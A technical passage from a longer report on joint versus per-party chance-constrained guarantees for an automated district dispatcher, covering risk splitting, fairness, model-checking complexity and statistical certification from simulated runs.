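It also left open whether having a permissible plan now guarantees having one at the next step. Without that guarantee, the district's dispatcher could find at six in the evening that no plan meets its limits. The dispatcher would then need a fallback, such as the plan with the lowest joint risk, and the verifier would have to include the fallback when computing the day's violation probability.

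### When the best split is exact and when it is hard to find

Even the best split can be stricter than the joint constraint, since it relies on the union bound. A split based on this bound is called a Bonferroni approximation. In *Optimized Bonferroni approximations of distributionally robust joint chance constraints*, Xie, Ahmed and Jiang (2019) worked out when the best split is no stricter than the joint constraint. They studied constraints that must hold for every probability distribution in a given set.

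One of their examples shows the possible losses. Two independent quantities are each equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. The planner must choose limits x_1 and x_2, each at most 1, so that both quantities stay within their limits at least half the time.

| Rule | Permitted limits |
|---|---|
| Equal shares of 25% | x_1 ≥ 0.75 and x_2 ≥ 0.75 |
| Best split | x_1 + x_2 ≥ 1.5 |
| Exact joint constraint | x_1 · x_2 ≥ 0.5 |

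If a unit of x_1 costs 10 and a unit of x_2 costs 1, equal shares give a total cost of 8.25. The best split gives x_1 = 0.5 and x_2 = 1 at a total cost of 6, which is also the true optimum. If a unit of each costs 1, equal shares and the best split both give a total cost of 1.5, compared with a true optimum of 1.41.

Xie and colleagues proved that the best split is exact when each constraint has its own uncertain quantities and the set of distributions allows any dependence among them. The set then includes the case in which no two constraints fail together, where the union bound is exact. An operator with no information about this dependence therefore loses nothing by using the best split.

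An operator who knows more about the uncertainty can divide the risk less cautiously. *Distributionally Robust Complex Chance-Constrained Optimization* (Madani, Lisser and Toffano, 2026) gives a rule for dividing a joint constraint exactly under one family of positive dependence. At one strength of dependence (θ = 2), twenty equal parties could each have 0.22% instead of 0.05%. For Gaussian noise, *An analytical safe approximation to joint chance-constrained programming with additive Gaussian noises* (Li, Kolmanovsky and Girard, 2019) divides the risk among independent sources of noise instead of among constraints. This method was less cautious than the union bound in two examples.

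Finding the best split can be much harder than solving the problem with equal shares. Xie and colleagues proved that finding it is strongly NP-hard in general. They constructed a problem in which the permitted risk is just large enough if every decision variable is 0 or 1, and too small if any variable lies in between. Dividing the risk then amounts to solving a large problem made up of yes-or-no choices.

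They also found conditions under which the problem is convex and a solver can handle it efficiently. Each entry gives the highest joint risk for which they proved this:

| What is uncertain | Only means and covariances known | Normal distributions |
|---|---|---|
| An error added to the planned value, as with the river's flow | 75% | 50% |
| A factor that multiplies the decision, as with a pump's output | 25% | about 11% |

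The district's 1% is well within the first row's limits. The second row's limits apply to the best case, in which the uncertain factors average zero, and they shrink as the average grows relative to the spread. If a pump's output has a standard deviation of a tenth of its average, the 25% limit drops to about 0.06%, well below the district's 1%. A solver may still find the best split beyond these limits, since the conditions are sufficient but not necessary. If all the decisions are yes-or-no, such as which pumps to run, and only means and covariances are known, Xie and colleagues provide a version that commercial solvers can solve.

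### Who bears the risk

The cheapest split assigns more of the risk to the parties that cost more to protect. Sometimes that rewards good behaviour, as when a factory installs a battery that makes it cheaper to protect and so reduces its share of the risk. But a village at the end of a long power line would get a large share because it is expensive to protect, and it can't do much about its location.

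Requiring Pareto optimality isn't enough to choose a split. A split is Pareto optimal if no party's risk can fall without another's rising, which is true of every split that adds up to exactly 1%, including one that gives A the whole allowance. *Pareto Optimal Centralized Risk Sharing with Multiple Agents* (2026) proves a related result for more general measures of risk. Under certain assumptions, a Pareto-optimal decision minimises a weighted sum of the agents' risks, but the sum may include only some of the agents.

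The simplest remedy is a cap on each party's share. With a cap of 0.7%, A gets 0.7% and B gets 0.3%, and the daily cost rises from 26.7 to 27.3. Equal shares would raise it to 28.3. The cap removes more than half of A's extra risk for little more than a third of the cost that equal shares would add. Moderate caps tend to add little cost because the cost barely changes near the best split. If the caps are too tight, there may be no policy that satisfies them all.

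Equal shares are easy to explain and don't require anyone to put a value on harm. However, they equalise only the permitted risk, so the actual risk can still differ between parties.

Under compensation, the operator keeps the cheapest split and pays A for its extra breaches. Compared with equal shares, the operator saves 1.6 a day and A's daily risk rises by 0.43 percentage points, so the saving would cover up to about 375 per extra breach. If a breach harms A by over 375 more than it would harm B, the cheapest split leaves the whole district worse off than equal shares would. The operator can avoid this by adding the compensation to the cost before choosing the shares. If it owes A 300 for every breach, the best split moves to 0.80% for A and 0.20% for B. However, someone has to measure the harm, A has a reason to exaggerate it, and money is a poor remedy for a party such as a hospital.

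In bargaining, the parties settle the split and the payments themselves, and the result depends on what happens if they fail to agree. Suppose the fallback is equal shares and a breach costs A 100. The cheaper split costs A 0.43 a day in extra harm and saves the operator 1.6, for a net gain of about 1.2. If they divide this gain equally, A receives about 1.0 a day. But if the operator can impose the cheapest split without A's consent, A receives nothing. Bargaining among twenty parties would also take time, and any one of them could hold out for more.

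The district's caps for the hospital and the river authority and its payments to the factory combine two of these remedies.

### When a party joins or leaves

Suppose a third party, C, joins A and B, and protecting it costs as much as protecting A. The three parties must now share the same 1% allowance, so the price of risk rises from 4.0 to 7.2 per percentage point.

| | A's share | B's share | C's share | Cost of protecting A and B |
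|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before C joins | 0.93% | 0.07% | – | 26.7 |
| After C joins | 0.48% | 0.04% | 0.48% | 29.3 |

A's risk falls by almost half, because the dispatcher can now impose less risk on each party. The operator pays 25.9 a day to protect C and another 2.5 to give A and B the stricter protection that the joint target now requires. An operator that charges C only for C's own margin would undercharge C. The stricter limits may also be impossible to meet, particularly if C draws on the same water.

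A departure has the opposite effect. If A leaves the original pair and the policy stays the same, B is still protected by its existing share and the joint guarantee remains valid. But an operator that optimises again could give B the whole 1%, which would make B's permitted risk about fourteen times higher even though B had done nothing and the joint guarantee hadn't changed. Departures are therefore a greater risk than new arrivals for parties with small shares.

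A contract can prevent this by setting a ceiling on each party's share of the risk. The ceiling is an individual guarantee for the length of the contract, and the operator can move the party's current share anywhere below it. Only the current shares have to add up to 1% or less, so the ceilings can total more. With a ceiling of 0.1%, B would keep most of its protection after A left, and the operator could reserve the rest of the freed risk for the next party to join.

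## What a joint guarantee costs when the model is analysed exactly

Power engineers have called joint constraints notoriously hard to enforce. In a model with finitely many states, verifying a joint guarantee takes no more computation than verifying individual guarantees for the simplest constraints, but up to billions of times more for others. While the operator is still looking for a policy, the individual guarantees can take more computation than the joint one.

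### One merged set of bad states

The river authority's constraint depends only on the present state of the district: the flow is either high enough or too low. For a constraint of this kind, let B_i be the set of states that violate it. A run breaks party i's constraint if it ever enters B_i, so it breaks at least one constraint if it ever enters the merged set

B = B_1 ∪ B_2 ∪ … ∪ B_20.

The joint check is therefore an ordinary individual check with a larger bad set. Once the operator has settled on a policy, the model is a Markov chain, and the verifier can work backwards from midnight. Let x_t(s) be the probability that a run now in state s enters B within the next t steps. It equals 1 for every state in B. For any other state, x_0(s) = 0 and

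x_t(s) = sum over next states s′ of P(s, s′) · x_{t−1}(s′).

The joint violation probability is x_288 at the starting state. If the model has a million states with ten possible successors each, computing it takes about 2.9 billion multiplications, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds. The twenty individual probabilities need one such calculation for each B_i, so the joint check takes a twentieth of their total computation. It also gives the exact joint probability, while adding up the individual probabilities gives only the union bound.

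### Constraints that need a memory

The hospital's constraint allows low supply for up to ten minutes, so the model's current state isn't enough to tell whether a breach has occurred. The verifier also needs a monitor automaton, a small machine that reads the run step by step and records just enough of the past to detect a breach. With five-minute steps, the hospital's monitor has three live states, 0, 1 and 2, for the number of consecutive steps with low supply. A step with enough supply resets it to 0. A third consecutive low step sends it to a fourth state, "broken", which it never leaves.

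The verifier then builds the product of the model and the monitor. Each product state is a pair (s, c) of a district state and a monitor state. The move from (s, c) to (s′, c′) has the original probability P(s, s′) if the monitor moves from c to c′ when it reads s′, and probability 0 otherwise. In the product, the hospital's constraint becomes "never enter a broken state", and the backward calculation works as before on a model three times as large.

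Suppose all twenty parties have monitors like this one. The individual checks are twenty separate calculations, each on a model three times the original size. The joint check has to follow all the monitors at once, because any of them might be one step from breaking. It can stop at the first breach, but until then there are up to

3^20 = 3,486,784,401

combinations of live monitor states for every state of the district. A model with a million states would grow to 3.5 quadrillion, and storing one number for each would take about 28 petabytes. The Bluetooth models mentioned near the beginning had more than ten billion states, which is tiny in comparison.

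That figure is an upper limit, because some combinations may be impossible. If the dispatcher always cuts supplies in the same order, a party's supply can be low only when the supplies of all earlier parties are low too, which leaves 231 combinations. If the dispatcher never lets more than two supplies run low at once, there are 801. An operator who expects to need a joint guarantee has good reason to choose a policy with such a rule, even if the policy is somewhat worse in other respects. The union bound from the twenty small checks is still an alternative that takes little computation.

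Some constraints require an event to happen. Suppose each party wants the dispatcher to fill its emergency water tank at least once a day. The individual check is easy because the verifier only has to compute the probability that a run never reaches a state where that tank is full. The joint check needs a record of which tanks the dispatcher has filled so far, and twenty tanks have 2^20 = 1,048,576 possible records. The verifier can merge B_1 and B_2 when a run must avoid both, because entering either one is the same as entering their union. Merging doesn't help with targets, because missing target 1 or target 2 isn't equivalent to missing any single set.

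A limit on many simultaneous failures requires memory even when the constraints are of the simplest kind. To bound the probability that more than three constraints fail in a day, the verifier must record which parties' constraints have already failed. Otherwise, it would count a party twice if its constraint failed twice. There are 1,351 ways for at most three of twenty parties to have failed, so the model grows by that factor.

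### Independent parts and a hard sum

A joint probability can be hard to compute exactly even for a small model. Suppose the district's cable A fails on 10% of days, cable B on 20% and transformer C on 5%, all independently. The hospital's constraint fails if A and B are both down, which has probability 10% × 20% = 2%. The factory's fails if B and C are both down, which has probability 20% × 5% = 1%. Both constraints fail if all three parts are down, which happens on 0.1% of days, so the joint risk is 2% + 1% − 0.1% = 2.9%.

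With more parties, this correction needs a term for every group of parties that could fail together. A computer can easily handle the million or so groups that twenty parties form, but sixty parties form about 10^18. Every known exact method has a similar weakness, and there is reason to think that no fast one exists. A party fails when all of a set of conditions on the parts hold, and the joint guarantee fails when any party does. Logicians call this form, an "or" of "ands", disjunctive normal form (DNF). *Notes on Randomized Algorithms* (2020) explains that counting the solutions of a DNF formula exactly is #P-complete, where #P is the class of problems that involve counting solutions that are each easy to check.

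The joint risk is hard to compute exactly if constraints can fail when one part is down while another is running. The statement "no constraint fails" can then express any satisfiability problem in the standard form that solvers use. If every part has a 50% chance of being down, the joint risk is 100% when the problem has no solution and less than 100% when it has one. A fast exact method for the joint risk would therefore quickly determine whether any satisfiability problem has a solution.

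An approximate answer is much easier to get. Karp and Luby published the classic method in 1983. For the district, it works as follows:

1. Add up the individual risks to get the union bound U, and choose a party i at random with probability p_i/U.
2. Draw a random day on which party i's constraint fails. To do this, put the parts behind its failure into the states that cause it, and draw all the other parts as usual.
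3. Check which other constraints fail on that day. Score 1 if no party with a lower number than i fails, and 0 otherwise.
4. Repeat, and multiply the average score by U.

A day on which three constraints fail can be sampled through any of the three parties, but it scores 1 only when sampled through the lowest-numbered one. The average score is therefore p/U, the fraction of the union bound left after removing double counting. In the example, the method picks the hospital two-thirds of the time and always scores 1. It picks the factory one-third of the time and scores 1 unless cable A is also down. The average score is 2/3 + 1/3 × 0.9 = 0.967, and multiplying it by the union bound of 3% gives p = 2.9%.

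The number of draws stays low because p/U can't be very small. The joint risk is at least as large as the largest individual risk, which is at least U/m, so on average at least one draw in m scores. *Exploiting Independent Subformulas* (2013) gives the running time as proportional to m/r² times the time to evaluate the formula once, where r is the relative error. For twenty parties and a relative standard error of 1%, about 190,000 draws are enough, however rare the failures are. Plain simulation needs about a million draws if the joint risk is 1%, and ten billion if it is one in a million.

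*Scalable Algorithms for Approximate DNF Model Counting* (2026) improves on this with a sampling method that determines during the run when it has enough draws and stops evaluating a formula as soon as the result is clear. In the paper's experiments, the method was at least a thousand times faster than earlier algorithms. The paper lists network reliability, the kind of problem in the cable example, as one use.

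Not every joint event is this easy to estimate. *Model Counting meets F0 Estimation* (2021) notes that approximating the count is NP-hard when the formula is an "and" of "ors". The event that all twenty constraints fail on the same day has that form if each can fail through any of several faults. An operator who has promised to limit simultaneous failures may therefore not be able to get even a good estimate of their probability this way.

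Karp and Luby's method can also avoid the 3^20 monitor states. *Notes on Randomized Algorithms* points out that it works for any collection of events if we know the probability of each, can draw samples from each separately and can test whether a sample belongs to the others. The twenty small checks on the monitored model meet the first two requirements. They give x_t for each party, and multiplying the probability of every move from s to s′ by x_{t−1}(s′)/x_t(s) produces random days on which that party's constraint is certain to fail. After the breach, the simulation continues with the ordinary probabilities until midnight. The verifier can meet the third requirement with almost no work by running all twenty monitors over one finished day. This removes the need to store 3.5 quadrillion numbers, but the answer is now an estimate with some chance β of being misleading.

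### When the operator still has to find the policy

Suppose the hospital's constraint fails at nine in the morning, and at noon another shortage forces the dispatcher to cut off one party. Under twenty individual guarantees, the day already counts as a failure for the hospital, so cutting it off again uses none of anyone's permitted risk, while cutting off the factory would use some of the factory's. The best decision at noon therefore depends on which parties' constraints have already failed that day, and there are 2^20 possibilities. Under a joint guarantee, it is enough to record whether any constraint has failed, as it was in reinforcement learning. For "never enter" constraints, the search then needs only two copies of the model.

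Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2008), in *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, studied the individual version, in which each property has its own required probability. Their algorithm decides whether some policy meets all the requirements and, if so, produces one. Its running time is polynomial in the size of the model. They set aside how the running time grows with the number of properties, because in practice the model is usually far larger than the list of requirements.

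The core of the method is a linear program for targets that end the run. Its unknowns are y(s, a), the expected number of times the policy takes action a in state s. For each state, the expected number of departures minus the expected number of arrivals must equal the probability of starting there. Each requirement adds one inequality: the expected number of arrivals in that party's target set must be at least the required probability. In state s, the resulting policy takes action a with probability y(s, a) divided by the sum of y over all actions in s.

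Etessami and colleagues illustrate the need for randomness with a choice among three actions. The first reaches target 1 with probability 0.6 and never reaches target 2. The second reaches target 2 with probability 0.8 and never reaches target 1. The third reaches each with probability 0.5. If someone requires 0.55 for target 1 and 0.25 for target 2, no single action meets both requirements, but tossing a fair coin to choose between the first and the third meets both exactly. The twenty parties need a daily lottery for the same reason.

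A policy may need memory as well as randomness. In another of their examples, a system can keep returning to one state for ever or leave it permanently for another, and the user wants a positive probability of each outcome. A policy without memory that leaves with even a small probability on each visit is certain to leave eventually. A policy with memory can toss a coin on the first visit and follow the result on every later visit, which gives both outcomes a positive probability.

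The linear program gets much larger when a run continues after it reaches a target, as the district's day does after a breach, because the product must then record which targets the run has already reached. The district could plausibly avoid this growth. If engineers take over after any breach and run the network by hand until midnight, and the guarantees cover only the AI's own operation, then every run ends at its first breach. The product then needs no record, and twenty individual caps add only twenty inequalities.

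### What makes the search hard

In *Percentile Queries in Multi-Dimensional Markov Decision Processes*, Randour, Raskin and Sankur (2014) analysed how computing time grows with the number of requirements. Most of their algorithms for several different quantities take time polynomial in the size of the model but exponential in the size of the list of requirements. They proved that the "reach every target" problem is PSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, including all problems in NP.

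One of their constructions shows where the difficulty comes from. Applied to the district, it has ten pairs of pumps, and each of twenty parties requires its own pump to run at least once a day. In the morning, chance decides which pump in each pair runs. In the afternoon, the dispatcher can run one pump in each pair, and to satisfy every party it must pick the one that was idle. It therefore has to remember which pump ran in each of the ten pairs, which requires 2^10 = 1,024 memory states. With twice as many pumps, it would need about a million.

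This construction and the hardness proof both require every target to be reached with probability 100%. Individual and joint guarantees are equivalent at that level, so the result shows that both are computationally demanding and gives no reason to prefer either. A known algorithm of similar complexity handles the joint version by building a product model that records which targets have been visited, then maximising the probability of visiting them all.

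"Never enter" constraints behave differently. *Model and Objective Separation with Conditional Lower Bounds* (Chatterjee, Dvořák and colleagues, 2019) reports how hard it is to find a policy that succeeds with probability 100%. If the policy must avoid every bad set, the sets can be merged into one, and the search takes time proportional to the size of the model. If the policy only has to satisfy at least one constraint on each run, the problem is PSPACE-complete. An operator who promised that the twenty constraints would never all fail on the same day would face this second problem, although that promise sounds weaker than promising that none would fail.

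For individual "never enter" guarantees below 100%, the general algorithm by Randour and colleagues takes time exponential in the number of constraints, and they left open whether this is avoidable. The running time is polynomial if all the limits apply to one quantity. For example, the river authority could ask that the flow stay above 3 cubic metres per second with probability 99.5% and above 2 with probability 99.99%. Any flow below 2 is also below 3, so the search only has to record the lowest limit broken so far, which takes three copies of the model instead of four. With twenty such limits, it would take 21 copies instead of about a million.

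### Long-run averages

The clearest measured gap between the two guarantees is for averages over infinite runs. The factory, for instance, might care about its average power over many years rather than on single days. Chatterjee and colleagues, whose download service example appeared earlier, put both guarantees into one linear program.

For individual guarantees, the program sorts runs into classes by the set of requirements they satisfy. It has a separate unknown for how often the policy takes each action in each class. Within a class, the averages must meet every requirement in that class's set. The total probability of the classes that include requirement i must be at least the level promised to party i. In an example with two requirements, each to be met on 80% of runs, the policy satisfies both on 60% of runs, only the first on 20% and only the second on the remaining 20%. It has to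 behave differently in the same state depending on which class of run it has committed to.

With twenty requirements, individual guarantees divide runs into 1,048,576 classes, one for each combination of requirements a run can satisfy. A joint guarantee needs only two classes, runs that satisfy everything and runs that don't, because once a run misses one requirement, it doesn't matter whether it meets the others. If the operator accepts averages that fall short by an arbitrarily small amount, three memory states are enough for a policy that meets the joint guarantee, while the bound for individual guarantees is 2^20 + 1 states.

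These figures describe one algorithm, and Chatterjee and colleagues didn't prove that individual guarantees alone require exponential time. Randour and colleagues found a polynomial algorithm for a more lenient average, which must keep returning to the required level but may fall below it in between. The policy can then favour each party in turn for increasingly long periods.

Chatterjee and colleagues proved that deciding whether individual and joint guarantees can be met together is NP-hard for long-run averages, by encoding satisfiability. In their encoding, the individual guarantees force almost every run to fix one truth value for each variable, and the joint guarantee requires some of those runs to satisfy every clause.

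The district's operator has chosen just such a combination, a joint target with caps for the hospital and the river authority. The proof doesn't cover constraints on a single day, and in any case the number of caps matters more than the number of parties. The search has to record whether the hospital has failed, whether the river authority has failed and whether anyone has. These facts combine in five ways:

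- nobody has failed;
- only parties without a cap have failed;
- the hospital has failed and the river authority hasn't;
- the river authority has failed and the hospital hasn't;
- both have failed.

Five copies of the model are manageable. Each additional party with its own cap roughly doubles the number of copies, so an operator should give separate caps only to parties that need them.

### Clocks

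The hospital's monitor counts five-minute steps, but a power cut can begin at any moment. A probabilistic timed automaton models this more accurately. It has clocks that run continuously and rules such as "if this clock passes ten minutes, the constraint is broken". *Probabilistic Timed Automata with Multiple Sure and Threshold Objectives* (Sproston, 2026) extends the search for a policy with several individual guarantees to cover these models. The standard method groups clock readings into finitely many regions, which gives an ordinary Markov decision process that existing algorithms can handle.

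The number of states in that process is exponential in the length of the model's description. Sproston showed that the problem is EXPTIME-complete even for targets that end the run, so exponential time is unavoidable in the worst case. Merging the parties' constraints wouldn't remove the exponential growth, because the clocks alone cause it. The policy may also have to randomise how long it waits before acting.

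In continuous time, a policy can also avoid breaking any afternoon constraint by making infinitely many decisions before noon, so that the afternoon never arrives. Sproston rules this out by also requiring that time goes on without limit with probability 100%. For the district, fixed steps need less computation and are probably good enough, provided that the meters detect dips between steps.

### Checking an answer that someone else found

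Programs that compute these probabilities have bugs, and a party that distrusts the operator may not want to rely on the operator's software. *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-Objective Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (Baier, Chau and Klüppelholz, 2024) describes how the verifier can produce a list of numbers that anyone can check with simple arithmetic.

In the simplest case, with one joint bound and a fixed policy, the verifier gives every state a danger rating of at least 0, and every state in the merged bad set B a rating of at least 1. In every state outside B, the expected rating after the next step must be no higher than the current one. The rating therefore can't rise on average before a breach, and a breach brings it to at least 1, so if the starting state has a rating of at most 0.01, the joint violation probability is at most 1%. An auditor only has to test one inequality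 per state and doesn't need to know how the verifier found the ratings.

Baier and colleagues extended certificates from a single probability to several requirements at once, covering claims that some policy meets them and claims about every policy. Their certificates can also identify a small part of the model that is enough to demonstrate the result, which could show the parties where a proposed guarantee fails.

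A certificate simplifies the auditor's work but doesn't shrink the model. It contains numbers for the states of the product, and each state includes a record of which targets the run has visited. If that record has a million possible values, the certificate can be a million times longer. Certificates are most useful where the product is small, as with merged bad sets or a few individual caps.

### The costs side by side

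The table assumes twenty parties. "Copies" means the factor by which the model grows, at most.

| Task | Twenty individual guarantees | One joint guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Check a fixed policy, "never enter" | 20 calculations, 1 copy each | 1 calculation, 1 copy |
| Check a fixed policy, monitors with 3 live states | 20 calculations, 3 copies each | 1 calculation, 3.5 billion copies; or an estimate by Karp and Luby's method |
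| Check a fixed policy, "reach every target" | 20 calculations, 1 copy each | 1 calculation, about a million copies |
| Failures that are products of independent parts | 20 multiplications | #P-hard in general, but feasible for 20 parties and easy to approximate |
| Find a policy, "never enter" | about a million copies; 1 if the run ends at the first breach | 2 copies |
| Find a policy, "reach every target" | about a million copies; PSPACE-hard in general | about a million copies; PSPACE-hard in general |
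| Find a policy, long-run averages | about a million classes of runs | 2 classes of runs |

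## Checking a guarantee from simulated or recorded runs

When the model is too large to analyse exactly, the verifier can run the finished policy many times and count the runs with a breach. This avoids the billions of combined monitor states, but leaves a chance β that the resulting bound is false. For a joint target of 1%, the number of runs needed differs by a factor of 24 between counting breaches for all parties together and counting them for each party separately.

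### The zero-failure test

Suppose a policy's true violation probability p is higher than the permitted ε. Each run is free of violations with probability 1 − p, so the probability that n independent runs are all clean is

(1 − p)^n < (1 − ε)^n.

If n is large enough that (1 − ε)^n ≤ β, a policy this bad passes with probability at most β. Taking logarithms gives the number of clean runs needed:

n ≥ ln(1/β) / −ln(1 − ε).

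For small ε this is about ln(1/β)/ε. With β = 5% it is about 3/ε, which is why the self-driving car needed three million clean miles. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) applies the same reasoning to a method for deciding when a language model should decline to answer. The method had no violations in 500 trials, but the paper notes that the true violation rate could still be about 0.6%.

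β doesn't tell us how likely it is that a policy which passed is safe. If operators submitted a million policies that were all slightly too dangerous, a test with β = 10⁻⁶ would still pass about one of them. An operator who changes the policy after each failure and tests it again gets a new chance of β every time. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026), a monograph on choosing a model's settings with guarantees, describes tests that stay valid when the tester decides during the test whether to continue, but these have to be set up that way from the start.

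The runs must also be independent, which simulated days can be but recorded days often aren't, because a three-week drought affects 21 of them. However, recorded days come from the real district, so they can reveal errors in the world model that no number of simulated days would.

### Three tests for twenty parties

With β = 10⁻⁶, the operator could run any of these tests:

| Test | Limit in each test | β in each test | Clean runs needed | Joint bound |
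|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint, directly | 1% | 10⁻⁶ | 1,375 | 1% |
| Each party at 1% | 1% | 10⁻⁶ / 20 | 1,673 | 20% |
| Each party at 0.05% | 0.05% | 10⁻⁶ / 20 | about 33,600 | 1% |

The first and last tests establish the same joint bound. With recorded days, the first would take almost four years and the last 92.

The direct test requires checking every constraint on the same run. Parties who want to keep their constraints private can each examine the run and tell the verifier only whether their constraint held. But if the hospital has records for one year and the factory for another, the direct test is impossible because no day has records for both constraints.

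If the parties share their runs, the second test is wasteful. After 1,375 days on which no constraint fails, the joint violation probability is at most 1%, and so is each party's.

A policy that only just meets the 1% target will almost certainly fail the direct test. Even a policy with a true joint violation probability of 0.1% passes only about 25% of the time. To pass 90% of the time, a policy needs a joint violation probability of about 0.008%, or one day with a violation in every 13,000.

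The verifier can be more lenient by allowing some violations in a larger sample. Solko-Breslin and colleagues use the standard method, the Clopper–Pearson bound, for the miss rates of redaction tools. After k violations in n runs, this bound is the violation probability at which k or fewer violations would occur with probability β. If k is 0, it gives the same answer as the zero-failure test. For a joint limit of 1% and β = 10⁻⁶:

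| Violations allowed | Runs needed | True joint probability at which 90% of tests pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,375 | 0.008% |
| 10 | about 3,430 | 0.20% |
| 100 | about 15,600 | 0.57% |

Extra simulated runs cost the operator money once, but a safer policy costs money every day, so permitting ten violations is usually better than permitting none.

### Dividing ε and dividing β

The last of the three tests for twenty parties uses the union bound twice. The operator divides ε by 20 because the parties' breaches may all fall on different days, and divides β by 20 because any of the twenty estimates may be wrong by chance. Since n is about ln(1/β)/ε, with m parties, dividing ε by m multiplies the number of runs by m, while dividing β by m adds only ln(m)/ε runs.

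| Parties | Direct joint test at 1% | Each party at 1%, β divided | Joint 1% through equal shares, ε and β divided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,375 | 1,673 | 33,600 |
| 100 | 1,375 | 1,833 | 184,200 |
| 1,000 | 1,375 | 2,062 | 2.07 million |

Even with a thousand parties, dividing β adds only 50% to the number of runs.

The operator doesn't have to divide β among the parties if it issues either a single certificate covering all of them or no certificate. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) proved this for any number of risks. If the hospital's risk is above its limit, for example, the policy passes the hospital's test with probability at most β. It must also pass the other nineteen tests to get the certificate, so the probability of a false certificate is at most β. Testing each party's risk against a 1% limit then needs 1,375 runs instead of 1,673, and testing against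 a 0.05% limit needs about 27,600 instead of about 33,600. However, a single failed test leaves all twenty parties without a certificate. The operator must also fix the limits in advance. If it instead publishes whatever bound each party's data support, it has to divide β.

The district's operator has promised a joint bound of 1%, with caps of 0.1% for the hospital and 0.5% for the river authority. With an all-or-nothing certificate, the hospital's cap determines the minimum number of runs: 13,809, none with a breach at the hospital. On the same runs, the joint test can allow up to 85 days with a breach somewhere. One strict cap can therefore require ten times as many runs as a moderate joint target would alone.

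### When each party can pass or fail separately

Some parties may want a certificate that doesn't depend on the other parties' results. The operator then has to control the family-wise error rate, which here is the chance of issuing at least one false certificate.

Dividing β equally is called the Bonferroni correction. Holm's correction is never stricter and often slightly more lenient. It uses each party's p-value, an upper limit on how often a policy that exceeds the party's limit would do this well in the test. For n clean runs, the p-value is (1 − ε_i)^n. The verifier then proceeds as follows:

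1. Sort the twenty p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with β/20, the next with β/19, and so on, until the last is compared with β itself.
3. Stop at the first p-value that is too large, and certify only the parties before it.

The gain is small for zero-failure tests. If all parties have the same number of clean runs, the first comparison still requires 1,673. If the numbers differ, the party with the most data needs 1,673 runs and the party with the least needs 1,375. The average is about 1,585, which is 5% fewer than Bonferroni requires.

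Holm's correction is valid no matter how the tests depend on one another. *Faster Block-Diffusion Serving with Distribution-Free Risk Guarantees* (2026) uses it to choose faster settings for running language models. One simulation used 800 samples to test five settings against a risk limit of 5%. Their true risks were 1%, 2%, 7%, 7% and 7%. The same random draws determined the losses of all five, yet Holm's procedure certified a setting that exceeded the limit in only about one of 4,000 trials.

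The practical effect of a correction depends on the number of groups. Salem and colleagues divided β among groups of questions that a language model might answer. With five groups, dropping the correction made almost no difference, and they report a material effect only when many groups are tested. Their results also show why an operator might want a separate guarantee for each group. When the mix of questions shifted moderately, a method that controlled only the average error exceeded the limit for some group in 47% of trials. Their method avoided this on one benchmark for two of the three models, but the share of questions answered fell by 22 to 37 percentage points.

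### Testing many policies and several risks

An operator may also want to test many candidate policies on the same runs and choose the cheapest that passes. Learn then Test evaluates the hypothesis "this policy exceeds its limit" for each candidate, with a family-wise correction across the candidates. The operator can then choose any policy that passes, even using the same data to decide. With 1,000 candidates and a Bonferroni correction, each needs 2,062 clean runs, compared with 1,375 for a single candidate.

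If the operator can guess which candidates are safest, it can avoid dividing β. In fixed-sequence testing, it sorts the candidates before seeing the data, for instance from the largest battery reserve to the smallest. It tests each at the full β and stops at the first failure. The procedure can certify a bad policy only if it passes the first bad one in the sequence, which happens with probability at most β. With a poor order, the result is still valid, but the test may stop before it reaches a useful policy.

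When there are several risks, each candidate's p-value is the largest of its separate p-values, again because a candidate must meet every limit to pass. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested this on an image classifier that had to reject at most 5% of familiar images and, when it answered, include the right class at least 99% of the time. They set β, the permitted chance of breaking either limit, to 10%. One of their procedures broke a limit in 10% of trials, so it used nearly all of β.

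Later work covers more complicated searches. The monograph describes Pareto testing, which tests only candidates that no other candidate appears to beat on every objective. Another method uses a graph showing which settings are likely to be more reliable than others. A third combines a few human labels with many cheap labels from AI judges, which would suit the bathing-spot constraint, since no instrument can check it.

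Other methods drop β and bound the expected loss. Conformal risk control guarantees that the risk, averaged over both the calibration sample and the next case, is at most ε. For the district, this would allow a procedure that gave a policy with a 2% violation probability for half of all possible samples and a policy with zero violation probability for the other half. The average would meet the 1% limit, but an operator with an unlucky sample would have a policy twice as risky as permitted.

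*MultiRisk* (Joshi, Sun and colleagues, 2025) extended this kind of guarantee to several constraints with an order of priority. In its experiment, two safety filters and an uncertainty filter checked a language model's replies, and the first filter to flag a reply replaced it with a refusal. With 500 calibration examples, the method kept each risk close to its target and produced more helpful replies than Learn then Test with Bonferroni. At most one filter acts on each reply, so the shares of replies replaced by each filter add up exactly to the total share replaced. An operator could get the same property by counting each bad day only against the first affected party on a fixed list.

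*A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (Bai and Ramdas, October 2026) shows how to use more of the permitted risk than conformal risk control does. In an image-classification test with a permitted risk of 15%, the original method had an actual risk of 14.21% and the new method 14.95%, and the new method's answers listed 17% fewer possible labels on average. The theory also covers several losses with separate limits, and each expected loss stays within its limit even if the user chooses among the certified actions after seeing the data. These are still individual guarantees, unless the operator combines the constraints into a single loss, as with the Seldonian algorithms.

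### One decision from many private data sets

The hospital and the factory may each have records that they don't want to share. A simple case shows that they can still get a good joint bound. Suppose each of the twenty parties tests the same fixed policy on its own n runs, all the runs are independent, and nobody finds a breach. If the true risks are p_1, …, p_20, the probability of this result is

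(1 − p_1)^n × … × (1 − p_20)^n ≤ e^(−n(p_1 + … + p_20)).

If the risks add up to more than 1%, the probability that every run is clean is below 10⁻⁶ once n reaches 1,382. So 1,382 clean runs per party are enough for a joint bound of 1%, compared with 33,600 for separate tests at 0.05%. The separate tests need more runs because they guard against all twenty samples being extremely lucky at once, which is far less likely than one lucky sample.

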